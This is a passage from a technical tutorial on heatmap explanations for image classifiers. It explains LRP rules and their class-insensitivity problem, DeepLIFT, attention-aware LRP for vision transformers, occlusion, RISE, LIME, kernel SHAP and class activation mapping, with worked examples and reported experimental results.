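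The gamma rule, another option for the middle layers, replaces each weight $w_{ij}$ in the basic rule with $w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+$. It equals the basic rule when γ is 0 and approaches the z-plus rule as γ grows. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses the epsilon rule near the output, the gamma rule in intermediate layers, and a rule for bounded inputs at the pixels. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses the epsilon rule in the classifier layers and the z-plus rule elsewhere.

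These choices can alter more than the look of a map. In the two-pixel network, they decide whether $x_1$ counts for the class, against it or not at all:

| Rule | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Gamma, with γ = 1 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 0.27 | 1.73 |
| Z-plus | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Composite: basic at the output, z-plus below | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested the composite approach by measuring how much of the positive relevance fell inside a box around the object. The test makes sense only if the network relies on the object, so they first checked that covering the object lowered the score more than covering the background. On photographs that often contain several kinds of object, a composite with the z-plus rule placed 31 per cent of the relevance inside the box when the object filled at most a quarter of the image. The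 basic rule placed 24 per cent there, and the z-plus rule alone placed 16 per cent. Spreading relevance evenly would have given 10 per cent.

The z-plus rule did badly because it tends to highlight every object in the image. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show this with a photograph of a cat and a dog. The uniform rules mark much the same areas for "Tiger Cat" as for "Bernese Mountain Dog", while the composite maps separate the two animals.

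### Why the last layers can stop mattering

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, explain why the z-plus rule barely distinguishes between classes. If one writes the relevances of a layer as a vector, the rule multiplies this vector by a matrix of shares, which are all zero or positive. The heatmap is the product of these matrices, one per layer, applied to a vector $v_c$ that selects the class:

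$$R = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n \, v_c$$

Multiplying by such matrices mixes the relevance until the neuron it started from has almost no effect on how it is distributed. Suppose that every layer has two neurons. The first passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the first neuron below and 40 per cent to the second, while the second passes on 30 and 70 per cent. After one layer, relevance from the first neuron is split 60 to 40, and relevance from the second is split 30 to 70. After five layers, the splits are 43.0 to 57.0 and 42.8 to 57.2.

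Sixt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an endless product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. (The conditions rule out, for instance, a limit matrix with two columns at right angles.) A rank-1 matrix can be written as $c\gamma^T$, and multiplying it by any vector *v* gives a multiple of the same vector *c*:

$$c \gamma^T v = (\gamma^T v)\, c$$

The early layers then fix the pattern of the heatmap. The later layers, which decide the class, can only change the strength of the whole map or reverse its sign, and normalizing the map for display removes the difference in strength.

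The effect was very strong in practice, even though real networks have a finite number of layers. Sixt and colleagues used the z-plus rule on VGG-16 to explain the scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" on one photograph. After they scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the L1 distance between them, which is based on absolute differences, was only 0.000371. A user would therefore have seen essentially the same picture whether they asked why the network saw a cat or a spaniel.

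They repeated the comparison on 200 images, using the correct class and a random one. They also sent pairs of random relevance vectors back through the networks and measured whether the two vectors converged to the same direction. With the z-plus rule, the vectors aligned almost perfectly, even in a six-layer network. They also converged with the common setting α = 2 and β = 1, although it lets negative relevance through. Raising the values to α = 5 and β = 4 weakened the convergence on VGG-16 but made the maps noisy. With the basic rule, the vectors did not converge, since the rule is a form of gradient.

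Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed because most images in the standard datasets show only one kind of object, and because people can always blame the network for an odd explanation. They add that some uses may still be valid. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, local low-level features may be enough to indicate the disease, and the rest of the image contains little conflicting evidence.

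### DeepLIFT

One related method in their comparison, DeepLIFT, passed. It runs the network on the photograph and on a reference image, such as a black or blurred one, and distributes the difference between the two scores among the pixels. It replaces the derivative used in backpropagation with the change in a neuron's output divided by the change in its input. This also deals with saturation. In the earlier example, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at *x* = 2, the ratio relative to a reference of 0 is 0.5, so the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, as with integrated gradients.

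DeepLIFT avoids convergence because it tracks positive and negative contributions separately and lets negative weights move relevance between the two. Its matrices therefore don't reduce to a chain of non-negative ones. When Sixt and colleagues blocked these transfers, the positive and negative contributions each formed such a chain and the method converged, as the theorem predicts. DeepLIFT still needs a reference image, which raises the same problems as choosing a baseline.

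### Replies to the critique

Composite rules are the most common remedy, and the cat and dog maps of Kohlbrenner and colleagues show that they restore some sensitivity to the class. Sixt and colleagues agree that in VGG-16 the fully connected layers, which use the basic rule, can change which regions of the image receive more relevance. But they add that once the alpha-beta rule is applied in the convolutional layers, the details within each region stay the same whatever the class. Such a map may correctly indicate the cat rather than the dog, but it gives little information about which features of the cat mattered.

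The remedy is even weaker in a 50-layer ResNet, because that network has only one fully connected layer and the averaging step below it sends the same signal to all 49 cells of the final grid.

Contrastive LRP computes the map for the chosen class and subtracts the map for all other classes. Contrastive Excitation Backprop makes a similar correction in the last layer. Both increase the difference between the maps for different classes, but Sixt and colleagues argue that neither fixes the cause of their similarity. If two maps are nearly identical, subtraction magnifies their small difference without adding any information from the later layers.

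Sixt and colleagues suggest propagating negative relevance more fully, as DeepLIFT does. Propagating only some of it is not enough, since their tests with α = 2 and β = 1 still converged. Gibaru and Nyiri propose a version of the alpha-beta rule in which α and β vary from neuron to neuron, so that more active neurons send more relevance to the inputs that excited them. In their tests on VGG-16, some rules produced more class-dependent maps than others.

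*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass as a game between two players, in which a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. Each rule then corresponds to a probability distribution over paths from the output to the pixels. When the researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, these distributions changed even where the heatmaps stayed similar. The backward calculation can therefore depend on weights that have little effect on the heatmap, which loses some of this information by adding up all the paths that end at each pixel.

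### Relevance for a single concept

Following only some of the paths can also make an explanation more specific. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) restricts the backward pass to chosen feature maps. The resulting heatmap can show, for example, where in the image a fur detector responded and how much this added to the score.

In the two-pixel network with the basic rule, the paths through $h_1$ give the pixels 1 and 2, and the paths through $h_2$ give them −2 and 1. The ordinary map adds these to get −1 and 3, so it doesn't show that $x_1$ supported the class through one neuron and opposed it more strongly through the other. Calling these separate results "concepts" assumes that each feature map responds to one recognisable thing, a simplification the method adopts.

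Gibaru and Nyiri start from a chosen region of the photograph and calculate which hidden neurons carry its relevance. In 200 photographs of cats and dogs, the head received about 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as the body, and the two regions acted largely through different feature maps. These results were obtained with the z-plus rule and their own variant, so they describe how relevance spreads under those rules and may not be specific to the class.

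### Rules for transformers

The rules for sums with fixed weights don't cover every step in a vision transformer. Self-attention gives each token a weighted average of vectors from all the tokens, and the network also computes the weights from the image, using a softmax. Each term in the average is therefore a product of two quantities that both depend on the pixels, so the method needs another rule for dividing the relevance between them.

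Layer normalization rescales each token's vector to a standard spread, so doubling the vector leaves the output practically unchanged. As a result, gradient times input adds up to almost zero, and nearly all the relevance disappears.

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies these two operations as the main causes of unreliable explanations. Its solution, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the normalizing factor as constants, so relevance flows only through the vectors being averaged. This conserves relevance, but the map cannot show why the network attended to some tokens more than others. Early implementations also left out the fully connected blocks between the attention layers, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

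Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, send relevance through the attention weights too. Their rules are:

- For a product of two factors, each factor receives half. If either one were zero the product would vanish, so neither has a better claim.
- For softmax, an input $x_i$ with output $s_i$ receives $x_i (R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j)$. Part of the relevance stays behind in a constant, since softmax gives positive outputs even when all its inputs are zero.
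- For layer normalization and for functions of a single input, relevance passes through unchanged.

Achtibat and colleagues tested the methods on ViT-B-16, a standard vision transformer with patches 16 pixels wide. They replaced parts of each image, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and measured the area between the two score curves, where a larger area means a better ranking.

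| Method | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 |
| CP-LRP with the epsilon rule | 2.53 |
| CP-LRP with the gamma rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP with the gamma rule | 6.19 |

Almost all the improvement over the older CP-LRP comes from using the gamma rule in the linear layers. The new attention rules add only 0.13, although they made a larger difference for some language models. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that good maps for vision transformers still depend on adjusting γ. A larger γ brings the rule closer to z-plus, so maps that score well on this test may still have the insensitivity to class that Sixt and colleagues found.

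A transformer needs a positional encoding to represent where each patch lies. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) shows that earlier versions of LRP ignored the relevance of this encoding, which violated conservation and lost the part of the explanation that concerns position. Researchers still disagree about whether to propagate relevance through the attention weights. *Playing the Network Backward* holds these weights fixed, as CP-LRP does, and reports that its adapted alpha-beta rule locates objects better on ViT-B/16 than all the methods it was compared with, including those designed for transformers.

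Many recent vision transformers merge patches or restrict attention to small windows. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) extended AttnLRP to five such networks in the obvious way. Deep inside the networks, the total relevance either fell to zero or grew to several times its proper size. The maps still did well in tests of whether the brightest pixel lay on the object, because a map's brightest pixel can be on the object even when its relevance sums to zero.

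Nishankar and colleagues restore conservation by breaking the attention and patch-merging steps into four kinds of operation (weighted sums, products, normalizations and rearrangements), each with its own rule. These rules cover many designs without new derivations, though vision networks that use recurrences instead of attention would need a fifth. Restoring conservation makes the relevance totals meaningful again, but the rule that produced the cat and spaniel maps also conserves relevance.

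Older rules can also fail on newer convolutional networks. The z-plus rule assumes that activations are never negative, as after a ReLU. Gibaru and Nyiri found that it lost part of the score on ConvNeXt-Tiny, whose hidden activations can be negative. Their own rule conserved the score on that network, and the version that sets weights by each neuron's activity ranked pixels best in a deletion test.

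## Region importance measured by removal, from occlusion to LIME

Removal methods need only a network's outputs, not every weight and activation as LRP does, so they work on any classifier, even one whose weights are secret. The result depends on which regions they cover, what they put there instead, and how they turn the classifier's new scores into a heatmap.

### Sliding a grey patch

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across the photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. They wanted to know whether a network had really located the object or was relying on its surroundings. If $x^{(i)}$ is the photograph with the square centred on pixel *i*, the attribution of that pixel is the drop in the score:

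$$A_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x^{(i)})$$

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, used a square 29 pixels wide and moved it 3 pixels at a time. The square fits in 66 positions in each direction on a 224 by 224 photograph, so one heatmap takes 4,356 runs of the network. They also tried five widths from 5 to 53 pixels and got different maps for the same photograph. The method has no rule for choosing the width. A small square may cover too little of an object to affect the network's output, and a large one cannot show which part of the object mattered. The fill can also vary. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that uses random pixel values instead of grey.

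Covering one place at a time also misses features that can substitute for each other, like the ears in the invented greyhound network. A square that covers only one ear never changes the score, so both ears get an attribution of zero. A method has to remove several regions at once to find such features.

### Random masks

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation), the method of *RISE* (2018), covers many places at once and chooses them at random. It draws a coarse grid of zeros and ones, typically 7 by 7, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the photograph and shifts it by a few random pixels. Multiplying the photograph by this mask *M* darkens some regions and leaves others visible. After thousands of masks, the attribution of a pixel is the average score, with each mask weighted by how visible it left the pixel:

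$$A_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[S_c(x \odot M)\, M_i\right]}{\mathbb{E}[M_i]}$$

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that for masks with sharp edges, this is the mean score over the masks that keep pixel *i*.

Suppose each mask keeps each ear with a probability of one half, independently. The logit is 10 unless both ears are covered, so its average is 7.5. Among the masks that keep the left ear, the average is 10, and the same is true for the right ear. Among the masks that keep the book, the average is still 7.5, because the book has no effect. RISE therefore highlights both ears, but since irrelevant regions do not get a value of zero, only the differences between values are meaningful.

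### LIME step by step

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also removes random combinations of regions, but then fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for text and tables as well as images. "Local" means that the simple model only has to imitate the classifier near one input. For a photograph, the procedure is as follows, with the settings of the standard software as Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe them:

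1. Divide the photograph into *d* superpixels. The default algorithm, Quickshift, groups pixels that are close together in both position and colour, and often produces between 60 and 100 superpixels.
2. Make 1,000 altered copies. For each copy, toss a coin for every superpixel to decide whether it stays. The 2016 paper greys out the others, while the software by default paints each one in its own mean colour.
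3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the class.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more it resembles the photograph.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence or absence of each superpixel.
6. Highlight the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the fit as a search for the best simple model *g* in a family *G*:

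$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z) \big( f(z) - g(z') \big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left( -\frac{D(x, z)^2}{\sigma^2} \right)$$

Here *f* is the classifier's probability for the class, *z* is an altered copy, and *z′* is the list of zeros and ones marking which superpixels that copy contains. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ adds up the squared errors of *g*. The kernel $\pi_x$ is the weight from step 4. It equals 1 for the photograph itself and shrinks as the distance *D* grows, and the width σ controls how fast it shrinks.

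The term Ω penalizes complicated explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues allow only models with at most *K* non-zero coefficients. Checking every set of *K* superpixels would take too long, so they select *K* with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients by least squares. They used *K* = 10 for photographs. The software uses ridge regression by default, which shrinks coefficients without removing any, so the picture is sparse only because it shows just a few superpixels.

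In 2016, explaining one prediction of Inception, a large convolutional network of the time, took about ten minutes. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) measured 4.4 seconds for a later version on a modern graphics processor.

For the greyhound's ears, giving equal weight to all four combinations of visible and covered ears leads to the fit

$$g = 2.5 + 5L + 5R$$

The linear model gives each ear a weight of 5. It predicts a logit of 12.5 for the intact photograph, where the true value is 10, and 2.5 with both ears covered, where the true value is 0. It is wrong by 2.5 for all four combinations of covered and visible ears, because no weighted sum can express "either ear is enough".

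### What LIME's coefficients converge to

LIME's copies are random, so its coefficients are too. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that they settle down as the number of copies grows. The limit depends on the classifier, the photograph, the superpixels, the fill-in and the kernel, and they give a formula for it. The proof needs a bounded score, which any probability is, and leaves out the ridge penalty, whose effect is small with 1,000 copies and about 100 superpixels. If the kernel is so wide that all copies count equally, the formula becomes

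$$w_j = 2 \left( \mathbb{E}[f \mid z'_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f] \right)$$

This is twice the difference between the average score with superpixel *j* visible and the overall average. For one ear, it is 2 × (10 − 7.5) = 5, as before. The average score with *j* visible is also the RISE value for sharp-edged masks, so RISE and LIME rank the superpixels in the same order in this limit.

If the classifier is itself a weighted sum of pixels with weights $\lambda_u$, the limit does not depend on the kernel at all. With $\bar{x}$ for the image in which every superpixel has its fill-in colour, and $J_j$ for the pixels of superpixel *j*,

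$$w_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u \, (x_u - \bar{x}_u)$$

For a deep network, one can replace each $\lambda_u$ with the averaged gradient from integrated gradients. LIME's coefficient for a superpixel is then approximately the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients, with the fill-in image as the baseline.

To test this approximation, Garreau and Mardaoui compared the five superpixels that each method rated highest. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in at least one. On small images and a network with one hidden layer, the index was 0.99. It fell to 0.71 for a 12-layer network, and on ordinary photographs it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for InceptionV3. An index of 0.35 means the two lists share between two and three of their five superpixels, while random choice would give an index of about 0.05.

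LIME's link to integrated gradients is therefore less exact than the convergence theorem. It requires a classifier whose output changes smoothly between the fill-in image and the photograph, and even then it applies only to the ranking of superpixels, since the coefficients differed considerably. A random forest is built from yes-or-no splits, so its gradient is zero everywhere and integrated gradients give every superpixel zero, although LIME may not. Where the approximation holds, integrated gradients need much less computation, about 20 gradients instead of 1,000 runs of the classifier.

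### Shapley values and kernel SHAP

LIME's kernel is a matter of judgement. Shapley values, which come from game theory, determine the credit from a rule instead. Start with every superpixel covered and uncover them one at a time in a random order. Each superpixel earns the change in the score at the moment it appears, and its Shapley value is the average of these changes over all possible orders. If $f(S)$ is the score when only the superpixels in the set *S* are visible, and *N* is the set of all *d* superpixels,

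$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \, \big( f(S \cup \{j\}) - f(S) \big)$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the superpixels in *S* come before *j*. In the greyhound network, whichever ear comes first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 5.

With 60 superpixels there are more than a billion billion sets, so nobody can compute the sum directly. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME's linear regression produces Shapley values if one drops the complexity penalty and uses the kernel

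$$\pi(z') = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|z'|} \, |z'| \, (d - |z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of visible superpixels. They called the method kernel SHAP. The weight is infinite when all the superpixels are visible or none are, which forces the linear model to match the classifier in those two cases. The attributions therefore add up to the difference between the score of the photograph and that of the fully covered image. Between these extremes, the two kernels differ greatly, as the weights for a photograph with ten superpixels show:

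| Visible superpixels | Weight in LIME (default kernel) | Weight in kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.0014 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

LIME gives almost no weight to copies of the image with nearly all regions removed. Kernel SHAP gives them as much weight as nearly complete copies because, as *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (2021) explains, they show the effect of a few regions in isolation.

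The choice of kernel affects how much credit goes to features that work only in combination. Suppose the score is 1 if three particular superpixels are all visible and 0 otherwise. Each has a Shapley value of 1/3, but LIME with a wide kernel gives each only 1/4. If the score requires five superpixels instead, the values are 1/5 and 1/16. Lundberg and Lee had already found in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) that the two kernels credit non-linear effects quite differently.

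In practice, other choices, such as how the masks are picked, can matter more than the calculation. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) recombined the methods' steps in over 300 ways and tested them on 1,000 photographs. They graded each map by how much faster the classifier's score fell when they covered the map's brightest pixels first rather than its dimmest. With thousands of random masks, the average grades were 25.8 for LIME's calculation, 25.6 for RISE's and 24.0 for kernel SHAP's. Kernel SHAP usually starts with the nearly complete and nearly empty copies of the image, and with that scheme its grade fell to 18.8.

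With only 50 random masks, LIME and kernel SHAP dropped to 6.8, but RISE still reached 16.0. This is probably because LIME and kernel SHAP fit a linear model, while RISE only takes averages. The photographs had about 49 segments each, so the linear model had about as many unknowns as masks and could fit the noise exactly.

### Assumptions behind the linear model

LIME's highlighted superpixels can be read as the parts of the photograph the classifier used only if three assumptions hold: the superpixels correspond to features the classifier responds to, filling in a superpixel is equivalent to removing it, and a weighted sum approximates the classifier well enough near the photograph.

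Users can check the last of these on every photograph, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggested reporting how well the linear model fits along with the explanation. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) treats LIME's output as meaningful only if the linear model predicts the network's outputs well. A common measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the scores that the linear model accounts for. It is 0.67 for the greyhound's ears.

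Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured it for a ResNet that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. The average was 0.39 with Quickshift and 0.22 with SLIC, another common superpixel algorithm. The best of nine ways of dividing the page reached only 0.57. With SLIC, the explanation therefore missed most of the network's response to the masks, and a heatmap of the coefficients does not show this.

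### Dependence on the superpixels

In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) tested the choice of superpixels on microscope images of blood cells. They trained a network to detect malaria and marked the parasite by hand in images of infected cells. For the 85 images the network classified correctly, they compared the marked area with LIME's most important superpixel.

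| Superpixel algorithm | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact Watershed | 0.98 |

The network was the same in every row, so the differences come from the segmentation. But Schallner and colleagues tuned the algorithms to maximize this index. Agreement with a hand-drawn area also measures plausibility, not faithfulness. They warn against treating the ranking as universal. Compact Watershed produces small, even superpixels, which suit a parasite but might work badly for large, irregular features.

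Automatic segmentation works worst on pictures whose colour boundaries don't follow the objects. Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021), in *LIMEcraft*, give partly hidden objects, noisy images and patterns such as zebra stripes as examples. Their tool lets the user outline the important regions by hand, which solves the problem only if the user already suspects which regions matter.

Garreau and Mardaoui's formula shows how LIME's coefficients change when a superpixel boundary cuts through a feature. Their test model outputs 1 if a certain shape is fully visible and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, LIME gives that superpixel a coefficient of 1 and all others 0. If the shape spans *p* superpixels, each gets a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$ when the kernel is wide. So if a second superpixel contains only a sliver of the shape, both superpixels get a coefficient of about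 1/2.

### Variation between runs

Running LIME twice on the same photograph can highlight different superpixels, because the software draws new random copies each time. The convergence theorem guarantees stable coefficients given enough copies, but the number required grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels. The bound also contains the factor $e^{4/\nu^2}$, where ν is the kernel width in the software. At the default width of 0.25, this factor alone exceeds $10^{27}$. This is a worst-case bound, and LIME is much more stable in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee stability with 1,000 copies.

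Lindl and colleagues ran LIME ten times on each of 100 photographs and compared the rankings of the ten most important superpixels. The average agreement was 0.89 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Telnoff and colleagues measured the rank correlation between runs over all the regions of a document. It was 0.43 with Quickshift segmentation, 0.79 with SLIC and 0.98 with a plain four-by-four grid. With fewer regions, LIME has fewer coefficients to estimate from the same number of perturbed copies.

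A stable explanation is not necessarily faithful. The four by four grid was the most stable segmentation in this test, but it did worse than SLIC when Telnoff and colleagues deleted the highest-rated regions first and measured the drop in score. A large square always gets about the same coefficient, but it contains both the features the network used and whatever lies next to them.

Many variants of LIME keep the segments and change the sampling or the regression. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) compare three of them in *Beyond Pixels*. SLIME uses the central limit theorem to estimate how many copies a stable result needs, BayLIME adds prior knowledge, and GLIME changes the distribution of the copies. On photographs with about 21 segments each, the variants made little difference to stability, and the choice of segmentation mattered more.

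### How near is "near the photograph"?

The kernel is supposed to keep the explanation local, but coin tosses produce hardly any copies close to the original. If a photograph has 100 superpixels, about 95 per cent of the copies lack between 40 and 60 of them. The default kernel gives these copies weights between 0.67 and 0.34, so it only mildly reweights an average over half-covered photographs. The 2016 paper instead first drew the number of superpixels to keep, with every number equally likely, which produces many more copies close to the original. *Non-identifiability of Explanations* used a compromise between the two, keeping each superpixel with a probability of 0.7.

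Narrow and wide kernels are both valid but measure different things, so a truly local fit would not always be better. In the greyhound network, a very narrow kernel leaves only the intact photograph and the two copies with one ear covered. The logit is 10 in all three, so both ears get zero, as with the sliding patch. A wide kernel also includes the copy with both ears covered, and gives each ear 5.

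Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, found the opposite problem in tabular data. They generated examples with eight features, some of which sorted the examples into groups while others decided the label within a group. With its usual sampling range, LIME mostly picked the features that defined the groups, even when other features decided the label of the example being explained. In one group where they cut the range to a tenth, LIME found the three features that mattered there. They did not test images, where users would have to change the share of superpixels that stay visible.

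### Filled-in images unlike any photograph

A photograph with half its superpixels greyed out looks unlike the photographs a classifier is trained on. Agarwal and Nguyen made 100,000 such copies from 200 photographs. A ResNet labelled about a fifth of them jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom), responding more to the pattern of grey patches than to the content.

One of their examples shows how this distorts an attribution. Given a picture of a freight car, the network assigned that class a probability of 0.83. The probability fell to 0.39 when a grey square covered part of the car, and to 0.003 when LIME's grey superpixels covered the background and left the car visible. Judged by these drops alone, the background would matter more than the car. If nearly all copies score close to zero whatever they contain, the regression has little variation to fit, and the heatmap changes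 with each new random draw.

Filling a region with grey can also remove too little information. Agarwal and Nguyen cut out the birds in 1,000 photographs and filled the holes in different ways. A classifier that recognised 92 per cent of the originals still recognised 26 per cent of the birds after blurring and 13 per cent after greying, presumably from the silhouette or the surroundings. Filling each superpixel with its own mean colour has the same problem as a black baseline. A superpixel of uniform colour is unchanged by the fill, so it gets little or no credit. Lindl and colleagues found a photograph of a sticking plaster in which the plaster did not rank first with any of eight fill colours.

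To fill the gaps realistically, Agarwal and Nguyen used DeepFill, an inpainting network that completes missing parts of pictures. Only 9 per cent of the birds remained recognisable, and the share of photographs in which LIME failed to locate the object fell slightly, from 28.1 to 26.6 per cent. Heatmaps from different random draws also became more alike.

Lindl and colleagues could not confirm that gain in stability. Agreement between runs was 0.72 with DeepFill and 0.85 with LaMa, a newer inpainting network, compared with 0.89 for ordinary LIME. The comparison may depend on the fill used in ordinary LIME. Agarwal and Nguyen used grey, whereas Lindl and colleagues used mean colours, which alter a photograph less. DeepFill's images were less realistic than those filled with mean colours, scoring 56.5 against 30.5 on a standard measure of the distance between real and altered images, where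 lower is more realistic. LaMa scored 6.7.

LaMa ranked the plaster first, and its explanations scored somewhat better in a test that crops the photograph to the highlighted area and classifies the crop. It takes about 12 seconds per photograph, nearly three times as long as ordinary LIME.

But an inpainting network can also undo the removal. When Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips, LaMa painted them back in from the red pixels left at the edges, and the classifier remained confident. Enlarging the mask by eight pixels solved this but also covered parts of neighbouring superpixels. When Agarwal and Nguyen removed the background and kept the bird, DeepFill filled the surroundings with feathers and beaks. LIME's random masks remove both background and object, so both errors can occur.

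Removing a region can show that it matters, but not whether its colour, position or outline is responsible, even if the fill-in is perfect. Hryniewska and colleagues therefore let users edit a region instead of removing it. In one photograph of a skin mole, changing the mole's colour switched a network's answer from a harmless mole, at 55 per cent, to a different kind of growth, at 99.8 per cent. Users can test a region's position or outline in the same way by moving or reshaping it.

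### Segments with a meaning

Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, name fidelity, stability and fit to particular domains as LIME's main challenges. Better segments could help with all three, and recent work replaces patches of similar colour with segments that are meaningful to people.

For documents, Telnoff and colleagues used text-recognition software to draw a box around each piece of text and treated the boxes as LIME's regions. Agreement between runs rose to 0.93 and $R^2$ to 0.56. Many documents in this collection carry printed identification codes that differ by class. Classifiers can use these codes as a shortcut, and earlier studies had found that they lose accuracy when the codes are covered. LIME with text boxes revealed this shortcut in 15 of 60 documents, where it ranked the code as the most important region. With SLIC, the code was among the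 top five in only 5 of these 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. A SLIC superpixel usually combined the small code with the blank paper around it, which diluted the code's effect.

DSEG-LIME, which Knab and colleagues propose in *Beyond Pixels*, divides photographs into segments using Segment Anything, a network trained to outline objects of all kinds. They tested it on 100 photographs with the classifier EfficientNetB4 and adjusted older segmentation algorithms to produce similar numbers of segments. Removing the highlighted segments changed the predicted label in 72 per cent of cases with DSEG-LIME, compared with 33 to 44 per cent with the older algorithms. Keeping only the highlighted segments preserved the label in 77 per cent of cases, slightly below the 79 per cent for Watershed, one of the older algorithms.

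DSEG-LIME's advantage in the removal test may come partly from the size of the regions it removes. Its explanations covered somewhat more of the photograph, and removing a segment that contains a whole dog removes the entire dog at once. Such a segment cannot show whether the network relied on the ears or the muzzle. Knab and colleagues address this with a second round that splits the most important segments into parts and runs LIME again.

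In a survey, 87 people gave DSEG-LIME's explanations an average rating of 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the best of the older algorithms. People naturally prefer outlines that follow objects, whether or not the classifier relies on those objects. DSEG-LIME takes nearly twice as long as LIME with SLIC, and Knab and colleagues expect it to work less well where recognising the relevant features requires specialist knowledge.

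## Grad-CAM and class activation maps

LIME runs the classifier about a thousand times because it uses only the outputs. Class activation mapping needs only one run because it uses the last grid of feature maps, where each cell corresponds to a place in the image. In many common networks, this method splits the logit exactly among the cells. Grad-CAM extends it to networks with different final layers, but the split is then no longer exact, and the map can highlight regions that have no effect on the score.

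### Class activation mapping

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM) as a way to locate objects with a network trained only on labels. It applies to networks that end as ResNet does, by averaging each feature map and computing a weighted sum of the averages. Let $A_{ij}^k$ be the activation of feature map *k* in the cell at row *i* and column *j*, *Z* the number of cells (49 in a 7 by 7 grid), and $w_k^c$ the weight that connects feature map *k* to class *c*. Apart from a constant term, the logit is

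$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k}_{M_{ij}^c}$$

The second step changes only the order of addition. The network averages each feature map over the cells and then combines the averages, but combining the feature maps first gives the same result. Doing so also gives each cell its own score $M_{ij}^c$, and the logit is the average of these scores.

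Suppose a grid has four cells and two feature maps. The first has activations 4, 0, 0, 0 and a weight of 3 for "greyhound". The second has activations 0, 0, 2, 2 and a weight of −1. Both maps average 1, so the logit is 3 − 1 = 2. The cell scores are 12, 0, −2 and −2, which also average 2.

CAM doesn't work on a network such as VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers after its last feature maps. To use CAM, one would have to replace those layers with an averaging step and retrain the network. Selvaraju and colleagues report that this raised VGG-16's classification error from 30.4 to 33.4 per cent.

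### Grad-CAM's two formulas

Grad-CAM avoids the retraining by using gradients in place of the missing weights. It first computes the derivative of the logit with respect to every cell of a feature map and averages these derivatives into one weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative results to zero:

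$$L_{ij}^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A_{ij}^k \right)$$

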